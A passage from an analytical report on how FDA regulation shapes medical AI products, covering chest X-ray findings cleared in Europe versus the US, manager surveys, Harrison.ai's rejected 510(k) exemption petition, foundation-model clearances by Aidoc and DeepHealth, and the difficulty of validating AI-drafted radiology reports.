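The chest X-ray comparison is strong evidence that regulation affects what firms file for clearance. All three firms had built software that could detect more findings than they had cleared in the US. Annalise gave its US product a separate name, Annalise Triage, and *Annalise.ai launches the most comprehensive radiology triage suite* describes it as "tailored specifically for the U.S. market". The US lists could be shorter for commercial as well as regulatory reasons.

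These cases can't rule out an effect on development, because a firm that needs US revenue to justify building a capability may never develop it for any country.

Suppose an extra finding costs $1 million to build. It would earn $800,000 in Europe after paying for European validation, and $2 million in the US before paying for US validation. If US validation costs $500,000, the firm earns $2.3 million from the two markets, which is more than the cost of building, so it builds the finding. If US validation costs $2.5 million, selling in the US would lose money and Europe alone would not cover the cost of building, so the firm doesn't build the finding and patients in both markets lose access to it.

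If adding the finding cost only $500,000, the firm would still build it for Europe and leave it out of the US version, which is the pattern in the chest X-ray products. Comparisons between countries therefore show how regulation affects what firms file for approval when sales in other markets can cover the cost of development. When those sales can't cover it, the firm doesn't build the finding for any market, so a comparison between countries misses regulation's effect on development.

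All three chest X-ray firms are based outside the US, which may make them less dependent on US sales, so American firms would be a better test. In the eye-care review, six of the 28 manufacturers had their headquarters in the US, and four of those six had products approved in Europe but none in the US. These four developed products they could not yet sell at home, which makes a large effect on development less likely, though the review could not include firms that gave up before reaching any market.

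Annalise's parent company has also kept building broader systems despite the short US list. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model* describes a model that can compare a scan with earlier ones and draft a report. The company trained it on about 6 million imaging studies and is seeking clearance in the US and the EU. For now, the model is available only for research.

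## What developers report: surveys, experiments and a petition to the FDA

Comparing products across countries shows which functions a US version lacks, but not why the firm left them out. The people who made the decision should know why. Researchers have surveyed managers and developers, and one firm explained its reasons in a petition to the FDA. But respondents may misjudge what they would do, and some want to change the rules.

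### An experiment on managers

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether reading about regulation changes managers' plans for AI. In August 2019, they recruited US managers online from health care, retail and transport firms with at least 50 employees. After they removed unsuitable and inattentive respondents, 1,245 of 2,610 remained.

Every manager first read a short passage about the spread of AI in business. The control group then read that firms need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The other managers read one of four texts about regulation. One described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make firms disclose and assess their AI systems. Another described the agency that oversees the manager's industry, such as the FDA for health care. The third covered existing law, such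 as liability for negligence, and the fourth covered California's new privacy law. Because the control text raised similar concerns, a difference between groups should reflect the regulation itself rather than a reminder that AI carries risks.

Managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, and the average was 3.4. Reading about the Act lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%, mainly at firms with revenue below $10 million. Reading about existing law lowered it at least as much, so many managers had apparently not been thinking about laws that already applied to them.

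The texts about specific agencies had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules deter adoption less than general ones. They may be right, but finding a clear effect for one text and an unclear effect for another does not show that the effects differ.

None of the texts reduced the total amount that managers planned to spend on AI. Managers who read about the Act moved about three percentage points of the budget into developing an AI strategy, mostly from staff training and purchased software. Across all industries, no text changed plans for joint research, patents or new products.

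Health care managers who read about the Act or the FDA planned to file more patents, the opposite of what one would expect if regulation discouraged development. There are good statistical reasons to be cautious about this result. The study compared four texts on 22 outcomes, which makes 88 comparisons before any split by industry, and about four would look significant by chance alone. Only around a hundred health care managers read the FDA text.

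The experiment also provides little evidence about narrow versus general products. A firm that plans to use AI in three processes instead of four could still use one general assistant for all three. Most of these managers would also be buying AI rather than building it. If expected rules make customers hesitate, developers will expect less revenue from a new capability, but this would affect narrow and general products alike unless customers thought the rules would burden one more than the other.

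The same four researchers later published a version that concentrates on ethical concerns, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In their summary for the Brookings think tank, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, they acknowledge that the findings concern intent, not behaviour. They add that regulation could slow innovation at firms that use AI while encouraging firms that produce it to invest in neglected fields.

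Researchers can check stated plans against conduct, but they rarely do. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on German tax advisers, linked survey answers to the job advertisements that the advisers' firms later posted. Information about automation raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. It changed neither stated hiring plans nor the number of firms advertising jobs, so the answers on hiring matched the conduct. The job data cannot show whether the firms adopted AI. A similar study of developers could link their answers to later FDA submissions.

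Expected rules may have more effect on how firms organise their work. In the US experiment, managers who read about existing law or privacy law planned to hire more managers. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They recommend that policymakers use anticipated regulation to encourage firms to build capacity for responsible AI. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is little evidence on how large such an effect would be.

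### Why firms abandon AI projects

Abandoned projects are more relevant to the question of what firms never build. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for them in a public database of AI incidents and in a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories, and a project could fall into more than one.

| Reason for abandoning the system | Public incidents (91) | Practitioners' cases (17) |
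|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Reactions from users, staff or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical and data problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

(For several categories, the text of the paper gives slightly different counts from its table, including 38 incidents with legal concerns.)

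The two columns describe different stages of a system's life. Organisations had already deployed 85% of the systems in the incident database before dropping them. The legal concerns in that database were mostly about data protection and rules for particular fields, such as those against discrimination in housing and hiring. Many of these cases therefore show organisations responding to existing problems rather than anticipating regulation.

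Practitioners more often described projects that ended before launch, and those seldom ended because of the law. The only one with a legal concern was an assistant for software engineers, and the respondent also ticked all five other categories. If legal concerns affected a quarter of such projects, a random sample of 17 would contain one affected project or none about 5% of the time.

But the sample was not random. Chappidi and Singh recruited through LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists, and five of the 17 systems had not been abandoned, though the respondent thought they should have been. Judging by the short descriptions, none was a medical device. Many were internal tools, such as software to summarise notifications for engineers, which no public body has to approve. Regulation could also have contributed to decisions recorded under other reasons, since compliance may be part of what makes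 a project too expensive. The survey is decent evidence that most AI projects are abandoned for ordinary reasons, but it cannot show how often an expected FDA review stops one.

### What device firms said about the FDA in 2010

Rogers took the estimates of FDA-related costs in the study of reclassified devices from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), which surveyed 204 device firms. The firms were mostly small and backed by venture capital, with a median of 33 employees. They spent an average of about $31 million to bring a 510(k) product from concept to clearance, including $24 million on activities that depended on or related to the FDA. For premarket approval, the average was $94 million, including $75 million on such activities.

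The survey recorded how long each stage of a project lasted and how much the firm spent per month during it, so the amount "related to" the FDA seems to include salaries and testing that a firm would have paid for without a regulator. This makes it more an upper limit on the cost of regulation than an estimate of it, and the figure for AI software should be lower.

A device manufacturers' association, the National Venture Capital Association and several state industry groups sponsored the survey and recruited its respondents. Makower ran a firm that develops medical devices and was a partner in a venture capital fund. The manufacturers' association sent the survey to its 260 members, and 80 took part. The venture capitalists could pass it on to roughly 750 firms they had invested in, and 131 of these gave usable answers. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and calculations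 but not the method.

Makower and colleagues acknowledge that firms with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but they also say that some of these firms didn't respond for fear of retribution from the FDA, which makes the direction of the bias less certain. According to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), the agency's spokesman criticised the low response rate and objected that firms approach the FDA earlier in a device's development than they approach European bodies.

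That objection matters for the survey's most striking comparison, in which firms reported an average of 31 months from first contact with the FDA to 510(k) clearance, against seven months in Europe. Only 15 firms supplied the US figure, because most did not contact the agency before filing. The US average from the first filing was 10 months. For premarket approval, the averages from first contact were 54 months in the US and 11 in Europe. A difference in when firms make contact would have to be very large to explain that whole gap.

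About 85% of respondents called European authorities highly or mostly predictable, while 22% said the same of the FDA. In 44% of cases, a key member of the FDA's review staff changed partway through the review, which would make its cost harder to predict.

On average, respondents' devices reached US patients two years later than patients elsewhere, partly because some firms had chosen to enter other markets first. MassDevice's *In FDA docket submission, survey of 510(k) users guides recommendations* reports that, in an industry-funded survey from around the same time, 76% of respondents' companies had taken a particular device to market outside the US first within the previous three years. These are effects on when and where firms filed for devices that already existed. A survey of firms with products in or through review would be unlikely to include firms that had given up earlier.

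### Harrison.ai's petition

The fullest public account of a developer's reasoning about AI comes from Harrison.ai, the parent company of Annalise, whose chest X-ray software had 124 findings in Europe and five in the US. In October 2025 a consulting firm, Rubrum Advising, petitioned the FDA on Harrison.ai's behalf. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the firm argued that manufacturers often hold back much of a product from the US market, seeking clearance for particular types of scan and narrowly defined diagnostic tasks, because the US process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI.

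Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if its maker already had a relevant clearance. Under the terms in the FDA's notice (Federal Register, 2025), a firm with one clearance for triage software could launch further triage products without a 510(k), and a firm with one clearance for software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities could do the same for other detection and diagnosis products. A triage clearance would not count toward detection or diagnosis, so Annalise's clearance to triage five findings could not have exempted a version that marks where an abnormality is.

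In return, firms would have to monitor their products after sale, let hospitals export the results, and supply the software only to sites that trained their users. The products would stay in Class II, and all existing special controls would still apply. For detection software, these include evidence that doctors read images better with its help. In principle, a firm would still have had to do the expensive testing. It would have avoided the submission and the wait, and the FDA would not have checked the test results before sale.

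The exemption would have made software that covers a long list of findings easier to sell, but it would have helped less with general systems. None of the four device types in the petition was software that drafts reports, which Harrison.ai is also developing.

Congress allows the FDA to exempt a Class II device from 510(k) review when that review isn't needed to assure safety and effectiveness. The agency considers whether the type of device has a history of false claims or inherent risks, whether the features that make it safe and effective are well established, and whether later changes could move it into another class. It also considers whether users would readily notice a change before it hurt anyone, or whether changes would add little risk. A petition for exemption is granted automatically if the FDA doesn't answer within 180 days.

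### What radiologists and patient advocates objected to

Harrison.ai counted 48 public comments. Most opposed the proposal, according to Carey's later report on the FDA's decision. The consultancy Innolitics (2026) tallied 20 of the comments and found that six supported the proposal, six opposed it and eight supported it with conditions, so the size of the majority may depend on how conditional support is counted.

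The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption but accepted that the petition had identified real problems. It argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next. A model trained on mammograms may do badly on lung nodules because the patients, the physics of the scan and the typical image faults all differ. Failures can also go unnoticed, since a missed tumour doesn't look like a malfunction. RSNA wanted the FDA to make predetermined change control plans mandatory and to let hospitals as well as vendors report when software performs worse than expected.

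The American College of Radiology (2026) consulted its members and took a less absolute position. Members worried that firms would interpret the exemption flexibly, and that the work of checking products would shift to clinics, which are not paid for it. Large hospitals might cope, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, the main source of information about how well a device performs. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted the exemption strictly limited to the product codes named in the petition, or perhaps fewer, and wanted firms to take part in an independent national registry. The College had an interest of its own, because it runs such a registry.

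The College came close to Harrison.ai's view on one point. It suggested that if only doctors qualified to read the images may use the software, the FDA could rely on the software's own accuracy and stop requiring evidence that it improves doctors' performance. Studies with doctors are a large part of the cost of clearing detection software, so this change might help broad products more than an exemption from filing would.

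The National Center for Health Research, a patient advocacy group, describes in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) how older detection software for mammograms spread widely before anyone had shown that it helped patients. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues found that the software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate in ordinary practice. Other research found more recalls and false positives without a clear reduction in deaths. This history is a good argument against relying on accuracy figures but a weaker one for the 510(k), since the FDA had reviewed software of this kind before it spread.

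The Center proposed that if the FDA allowed any exemptions, it should limit them to low-risk tools with a narrowly defined intended use. A developer who expected such a rule would have a reason to split a broad product into simple tools, or to build only the simple ones.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA turned the petition down on April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before the 180 days ran out. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes from the 16-page letter. The agency mainly objected that a clearance is a judgement about one device compared with one predicate, and doesn't certify that the manufacturer is good at developing such devices or will use the same methods next time.

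According to the letter, much of the work on one finding may not carry over to another. For each condition, the firm needs people who understand how doctors handle it, images that represent the right patients, and a way to establish the correct answer for each image. A panel of radiologists might determine from an X-ray whether a lung has collapsed, but establishing whether a suspicious mammogram shows cancer often requires a biopsy.

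Software that searches an image for abnormalities needs a different test from software that scores an abnormality the doctor has already marked. The FDA therefore rejected the idea that clearance for one could substitute for clearance for the other.

It also denied that radiologists would readily notice errors. When software flags a mammogram, the doctor may be unable to tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This limits how far doctors can verify radiology AI. They can check whether what the software marked looks suspicious, but they may not be able to tell from the image whether it is cancer.

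To support its case, the agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one detection or diagnosis product code over several years. It found that reviewers had put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the firms had earlier clearances for similar software.

Harrison.ai cited the same statistic in its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations. Both readings are plausible. If experienced firms keep submitting inadequate tests, one clearance is a poor reason to trust the next product. But when every successful applicant has had to stop and answer questions about testing, the requirements may be unclear or excessive. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the reviewers asked for and whether the answers changed their view of the device.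 Either way, the figure is evidence against the assumption that developers can expect a smooth review if their product fits an established product code.

The FDA suggested that firms could achieve some of the petition's aims through predetermined change control plans. Harrison.ai replied that these plans would not remove the main obstacle, which is the evidence required for a product with many findings. It asked the agency to accept tests of the software alone in place of studies with doctors, and to use more data from hospitals abroad.

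The FDA refused to assume that evidence for one task covers another, so much of the cost of validation rises with the number of tasks. Its reported reasons did not include an objection to broad products in themselves, and less than three months earlier it had cleared Qure's software for six wide categories of chest abnormality. A developer who takes the letter seriously will expect to pay that validation cost for each new kind of finding, and will start with the ones where images and correct answers are easy to get.

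### How far to trust the petitioner

Harrison.ai stood to gain more than most companies because it already had nine FDA clearances covering 13 indications when it replied. The exemption would have applied to it at once, while a start-up would first have had to get a product through the ordinary process. Harrison.ai's description of its own products is still credible, because anyone can compare the US and European labels. Its claim that regulation, not technology, explains the gap is harder to check, since its US choices could also reflect what American hospitals will pay for.

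The petition is also not independent of the other evidence on this gap. It reproduced a slide by Dreyer, who has disclosed ties to the company, and the company's claim that AI assists with about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks matches Dreyer's count. The petition and a blog post repeat this figure, so they don't count as separate findings.

Harrison.ai's most useful point in the reply is that the FDA records withdrawn and unsuccessful applications but does not systematically track when firms remove findings or narrow a product's use after feedback from the agency. The company calls these changes "invisible self-censorship" and concedes that they may sometimes be appropriate.

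The FDA could measure part of this effect by comparing what firms propose in early meetings with what the agency eventually clears. This would provide a count where there is now only the petitioner's claim, and it would show whether reviewers mostly object to rare findings, open-ended functions or weak tests. It would miss any finding that a firm dropped before the first meeting because it expected objections. To identify those, researchers would need the firm's earlier product plans, or at least the list of findings in its European version when the firm first approached the FDA.

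## Broader AI systems in medicine: new clearances and products outside approval

Foundation models are a hard test of the claim that regulation narrows medical AI, because they make extra functions easy to add. If expected review keeps products narrow, firms with these models should still seek clearance for only a few functions and sell their broader software where no review applies. In 2026 the FDA cleared at least three imaging products built on foundation models. Two developers announced software that drafts whole radiology reports, and general chatbots now answer health questions without device review.

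### Aidoc's eleven findings

In January 2026 the FDA cleared a product from the Israeli firm Aidoc that flags urgent problems on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* (Hall, 2026) reports 14 cleared indications, 11 of them new. The FDA summary lists those 11 and gives accuracy figures for each, including specificity, the share of scans without the finding that the software correctly does not flag.

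| Finding | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abscess in the abdomen or pelvis | 0.992 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Poor blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall | 0.988 | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Kidney stone causing a blockage | 0.986 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
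| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 | 96.5% | 96.4% |

Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The area under the curve had to exceed 0.95 for every finding. Each set of 280 contained between 139 and 154 scans that showed the finding, close to the 138 positive cases that the usual formula requires. So Aidoc had to find roughly as many positive cases for the eleventh finding as for the first. It used many scans in more than one set, so it needed 1,769 different scans instead of 3,080.

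Testing the findings one at a time does not show what happens when all eleven run together. If the errors were independent, the specificities in the table imply that about 24% of scans with none of these problems would still set off at least one false flag. If the errors all fell on the same few scans, the figure would be about 4%. A radiologist whose queue the software reorders would want to know which is closer. (Ordinary patients may also differ from the test scans, about half of which showed the finding in question.)

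The predicate was Aidoc's own software for a single emergency, aortic dissection, which is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The FDA accepted that the two products have the same intended use because both flag conditions that need quick attention, even though appendicitis has little in common with a torn aorta. Both products use modules that Aidoc fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, meaning one that does not keep learning after release.

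As of late 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device that keeps changing by itself. A developer who expects that to continue has a reason to lock a general model before putting it into a medical product. This effect on development is small, and it constrains how the model behaves over time rather than how many things it can do.

Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) helps explain how the predicate became available. The public summary for the aortic dissection product described it only as a deep learning algorithm trained on labelled images. By May 2026, only two 510(k) summaries used the term "foundation model", both for Aidoc products. Innolitics argues that firms describe new models in familiar terms to make equivalence easier to show and to reveal less to competitors.

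That is plausible, and Innolitics has direct experience with such submissions. But it also sells help with them, and its count of 14 cleared devices linked to foundation models is generous. It includes a prostate pathology product that, by Innolitics' own account, predates its maker's foundation model and runs on an older design. The familiar wording also has an innocent explanation, because the FDA reviews a device's use and test results, and the model's training method may add little to either.

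According to *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, a page in an independent database of FDA records, Aidoc's 11-finding product had no authorised change control plan, and its review took 112 days. Aidoc added the next findings through another submission, for a second product built on the same foundation model. The FDA cleared that product in February 2026, and its official name lists all four of its findings: collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation.

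The FDA therefore cleared Aidoc's general model as a list of separately validated claims. But the list is longer than it used to be, because Aidoc won clearance for eleven findings in one submission instead of filing for them separately. Two months earlier, another firm, a2z Radiology AI, had won clearance for a single device that covers seven urgent findings on abdominal CT. The 510(k) route seems to allow fairly broad devices within triage, where testing is relatively cheap.

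It has less effect on the kind of output. Aidoc's product shows the doctor a compressed, low-quality, grey preview of the relevant image, captioned as not for diagnostic use. Because the product must stay within the triage category, the preview does not point out an inflamed appendix, though doctors would probably find that more useful.

### DeepHealth's four categories

DeepHealth, a US imaging software company, received clearance for a chest X-ray product in September 2026. Unlike Aidoc's triage software, it marks where the suspected abnormality is. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a foundation model that learned from large volumes of chest X-rays, and a product that detects four categories of finding:

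- nodules
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung
- abnormalities of the central chest and the roots of the lungs
- abnormalities of the space around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung

The same underlying model already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year for European customers. DeepHealth told the publication that the model should speed up the development of further findings.

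The French firm Gleamer makes the product, which was cleared in the US as ChestView US, according to Sectra's *Chest Xray*, a page in an online marketplace for imaging software. The FDA had cleared an earlier version in February 2025 for the same four categories. The summary of that version describes its method as supervised deep learning and does not mention a foundation model. So the move to a more general model, as DeepHealth presents it, did not change the list of findings.

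The 2025 version shows how much a product can differ from its predicate. Gleamer compared it with Aorta-CAD, an Imagen Technologies product that marks two abnormalities of the aorta, neither of which is on Gleamer's list. The FDA agreed that this difference did not create a new intended use, because both products help doctors by marking suspicious regions on chest X-rays.

Gleamer tested the software alone on 3,884 cases. The area under the curve ranged from 0.922 for the central chest to 0.973 for the space around the lungs. Gleamer also had doctors read 240 cases with and without the software. Emergency doctors gained much more than radiologists in the results Innolitics lists by finding. For abnormalities around the lungs, the software raised emergency doctors' area under the curve by 0.127 and radiologists' by 0.034.

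These results are for the 2025 software. They don't show which predicate, tests or change plan supported the 2026 clearance, and a new underlying model could perform better or worse. For comparison, Qure's broad chest X-ray product has a change control plan, according to *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (Hall, 2026).

In the 2025 design, the software prints its list of four categories under every image, even when it marks nothing. A doctor who sees no box therefore knows that the software checked for a collapsed lung but not for a broken rib. A more general product with no fixed list couldn't provide this information, so an unmarked image would be harder to interpret.

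Neither clearance proves that the rules restricted either product. Aidoc and DeepHealth may have filed for the findings that hospitals most wanted, or the only ones on which their models were good enough. But both companies left the generality of their models out of their claims. The general models still made development cheaper, while the labels covered specific abnormalities in specific groups of patients.

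### Software that drafts the whole report

The firms are now trying to sell more of their systems' general capabilities. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a Breakthrough designation to First Read, which analyses a chest X-ray and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). First Read would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026).

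The FDA refused Harrison.ai's request for an exemption in April, and in November the company announced its own Breakthrough Device Designation. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's software uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history.

A Breakthrough designation speeds up review but is not clearance, and Harrison.ai says in its announcement that the software is for investigational use only. The company also says there that 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. The eventual share should be higher, because some of the others are recent and may still be authorised.

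Aidoc is also pursuing a narrower product alongside its broad one. In September it received another Breakthrough designation for chest X-ray software, as Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*. The software flags only two problems, lung collapse and air trapped in the centre of the chest. A firm unsure how the FDA will judge software that writes reports might well want a triage product for the same images that it knows how to test.

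### Why free text is harder to validate

An examiner can check a yes-or-no output against one correct answer, but a report contains many statements, any of which may be wrong. If a draft makes 20 statements and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of drafts would contain at least one error. An examiner would need more than that error rate to judge whether the software is safe, because placing a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body matters far more than leaving out an old, healed fracture.

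Counting the errors is also difficult. Two good radiologists can describe the same image in different words, while "no collapsed lung" and "collapsed lung" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops such systems, told the FDA's digital health advisers in November 2024 that standard measures of text similarity don't capture medical context. Rajpurkar's team has built alternatives that check for medical accuracy, anatomical context and negation, and one that grades errors by clinical importance, according to the meeting's minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024).

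A generative model may also write a different report each time it is given the same image, so an examiner has to run it repeatedly and decide how much variation to accept. A locked triage algorithm normally avoids this problem because it gives the same scan the same score.

At the meeting, the FDA's Aldo Badano set out three ways to evaluate generative products, each with a weakness:

| Method | Main attraction | Main weakness |
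|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with standard datasets | Large-scale comparison of models | A model may fit the dataset too closely |
| Judgement by experts | Adaptable and clinically relevant | Expensive and subjective |
| Judgement by another AI model | Automated | Information may leak between the models |

The advisers did not pick one, but proposed that developers report the usual accuracy figures for the intended use, along with rates of error and hallucination (fabricated content), the severity of errors, the repeatability of outputs, expert evaluations and stress-test results. They also wanted a plan for monitoring after sale, especially when the developer knows little about the underlying foundation model, which is often the case because another company trained it.

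This list is sensible, but it does not include a pass mark, such as the number of invented findings allowed per thousand reports. It also leaves open whether report-writing software that misses fewer tumours would be allowed more invented findings. Aidoc, by contrast, knew the required score for its triage software before it began testing.

Pratik Shah, an adviser, suggested either narrowing the scope of models whose training was not fully clinical or testing which outputs people prefer. Preference is easy to measure but risky as evidence, since a fluent report can be wrong. Rajpurkar told the committee that evaluators often preferred reports written by experts, particularly for abnormal cases. He also said that AI drafts saved time and increased radiologists' confidence, but more confidence helps patients only when the draft is right.

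The American College of Radiology has begun to study what happens after the draft. Bernardo Bizzo, who presented its monitoring programme, proposed tracking the clinically meaningful changes that radiologists make between the draft and the final report. This would be inexpensive and would cover every finding, including rare ones. It would miss errors that the radiologist doesn't notice, because they leave no change to count. An independent reading of a sample of final reports could help catch those errors.

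Harrison.ai's early results illustrate the difficulty of evaluating draft radiology reports. In a pilot study, its drafts cut reporting time by 49%. Across 14 findings that call for prompt action, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. These figures from the developer are encouraging, but the second covers only 14 of the findings an open-ended report could include, and neither measures how often a draft led a radiologist to report something false.

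The FDA does not appear to object to automated reporting as such. In August 2026 it cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and characterises lesions on breast ultrasound and then creates a report (Reuter, 2026, *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*). The product covers one organ and one type of scan. Radiologists also have a standard vocabulary for describing breast lesions, which makes a report much easier to check than a free description of everything visible on a chest X-ray.

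### The rules for staying outside device review

Some broad products need no clearance. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA sorted generative AI products into three groups. Those in the first are probably not devices, such as software for running a health care facility, training material for professionals, and tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Those in the second, such as reminders for patients with chronic diseases and software that automates simple tasks for doctors, may legally be devices, but the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. Products in the third group analyse a particular patient's information to give specific output for diagnosis or treatment, and the FDA regulates them.

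For decision support, the 2016 law sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them to escape the definition of a device:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
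4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

These conditions do not limit how many diseases a product can cover. An assistant that reads records and cites guidelines could cover all of medicine and still qualify for the exemption, but software that looks for a single abnormality on an X-ray cannot qualify, even if it shows its reasoning clearly. The exemption therefore pushes developers away from images and toward text and tools that show their reasoning, and if anything it favours general systems over narrow ones.

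The FDA's interpretation of the conditions also affects design. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation generally counted as a device, while software that offered several options could be exempt, so developers had a reason to display a list even when only one option made sense. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

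The condition on images splits radiology reporting in two. Software that reads an X-ray and writes the report needs clearance. Software that turns a radiologist's dictated findings into a finished report never analyses the image, so it has a much better case for exemption. The two could run on the same language model and produce the same paragraph. Harrison.ai already has a reporting system with AI dictation in use at a radiology practice, while its image-based report writer remains investigational. (How the FDA would classify the dictation system depends on exactly what it does.)

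### Wellness products, note-takers and chatbots

The FDA's wellness policy covers low-risk products that make only general wellness claims, so whether a product qualifies can depend heavily on how it is described. In July 2025 the agency sent WHOOP a warning letter about a feature of its fitness wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure.

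Six months later, the agency revised its wellness guidance. The new version allows for wearable devices that estimate blood pressure without piercing the skin, provided the maker doesn't offer the numbers for diagnosing or managing disease. Here the agency moved the regulatory boundary toward a product that already existed. Other firms can now build similar features and write their marketing to fit the guidance. The measurement may be no different from one a regulated device would make.

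Makers of note-taking software rely mostly on the exclusion for administrative work. The exclusion clearly applies while the software only records what happened. But FDA staff pointed out in 2024 that a generative tool summarising a consultation might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. The software would then have performed a diagnostic function for that patient, even though the firm did not intend to sell a diagnostic product.

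HCA Healthcare, a US hospital company, described a similar tool to the FDA's advisers. It prepares information for the next nurse at a change of shift, and the company says it is not a medical device. Nurses rated its output for factuality, coverage, organisation, conciseness and helpfulness, and the company used the ratings to improve the tool. A tool outside device review can therefore still be tested, but the hospital chooses the measures and decides what is good enough.

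General chatbots are the broadest products. A chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify for the decision-support exemption, which covers only advice to professionals, so its maker has to avoid a medical intended use. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which let users connect their medical records and fitness apps, and stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That disclaimer is evidence of intended use but isn't conclusive.

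A disclaimer does not change what the model can produce. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Decision Support*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave two popular models a range of clinical scenarios. Both readily produced specific advice of the kind that would make purpose-built software count as a medical device. A developer of narrow software can remove a diagnostic function to stay outside the rules, but a general model's diagnostic ability comes with its other abilities, and suppressing it reliably is a separate technical problem.

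### Whether regulation suppresses general capability or moves it

The products of 2026 suggest that expected regulatory review did not stop Aidoc, Harrison.ai or DeepHealth from developing general systems. Aidoc and Harrison.ai built report-writing systems before either had clearance to sell one, and Aidoc and DeepHealth trained general models as the basis for products that detect a short list of findings. Expected review may have stopped smaller firms, which have fewer cleared products to pay for the research, but firms that were stopped would not appear in product announcements.

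The evidence that regulation shifts general capabilities is stronger, though part of the shift would have happened anyway. Hospitals want help with paperwork, doctors can correct a bad note, and language models were good at text before they were good at X-rays. Those reasons alone could explain why note-taking tools reached hospitals before report-writing tools. The law more clearly influences details such as unmarked preview images and chatbot disclaimers.

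Researchers could use the January 2026 revisions to test whether the old rules were shaping products, by comparing product versions and release notes from 2025 with those from 2026. If the rules were shaping products, developers of exempt decision support should have started replacing lists of options with single recommendations soon after the change, while developers of image software, whom the revisions did not help, should have changed nothing. A quick switch would suggest that firms already had the capability and had been withholding it.

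Whether a product counts as a medical device determines how much the public learns about it. Aidoc had to test its software against a fixed standard, and anyone can look up how often it missed appendicitis in that test. The company also has continuing duties, noted in its clearance letter, such as reporting harm to patients and controlling changes to the design. The developer of a product outside the definition of a device has none of these duties to the FDA, even if far more people use the product.

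*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) does provide some evidence, from a randomised trial of two note-taking tools among 238 doctors. This is a better design than the studies of stored images behind most clearances, but the trial mainly measured how long doctors spent on notes and how they felt about their work. The doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial was too small to show much about rare harm to patients.

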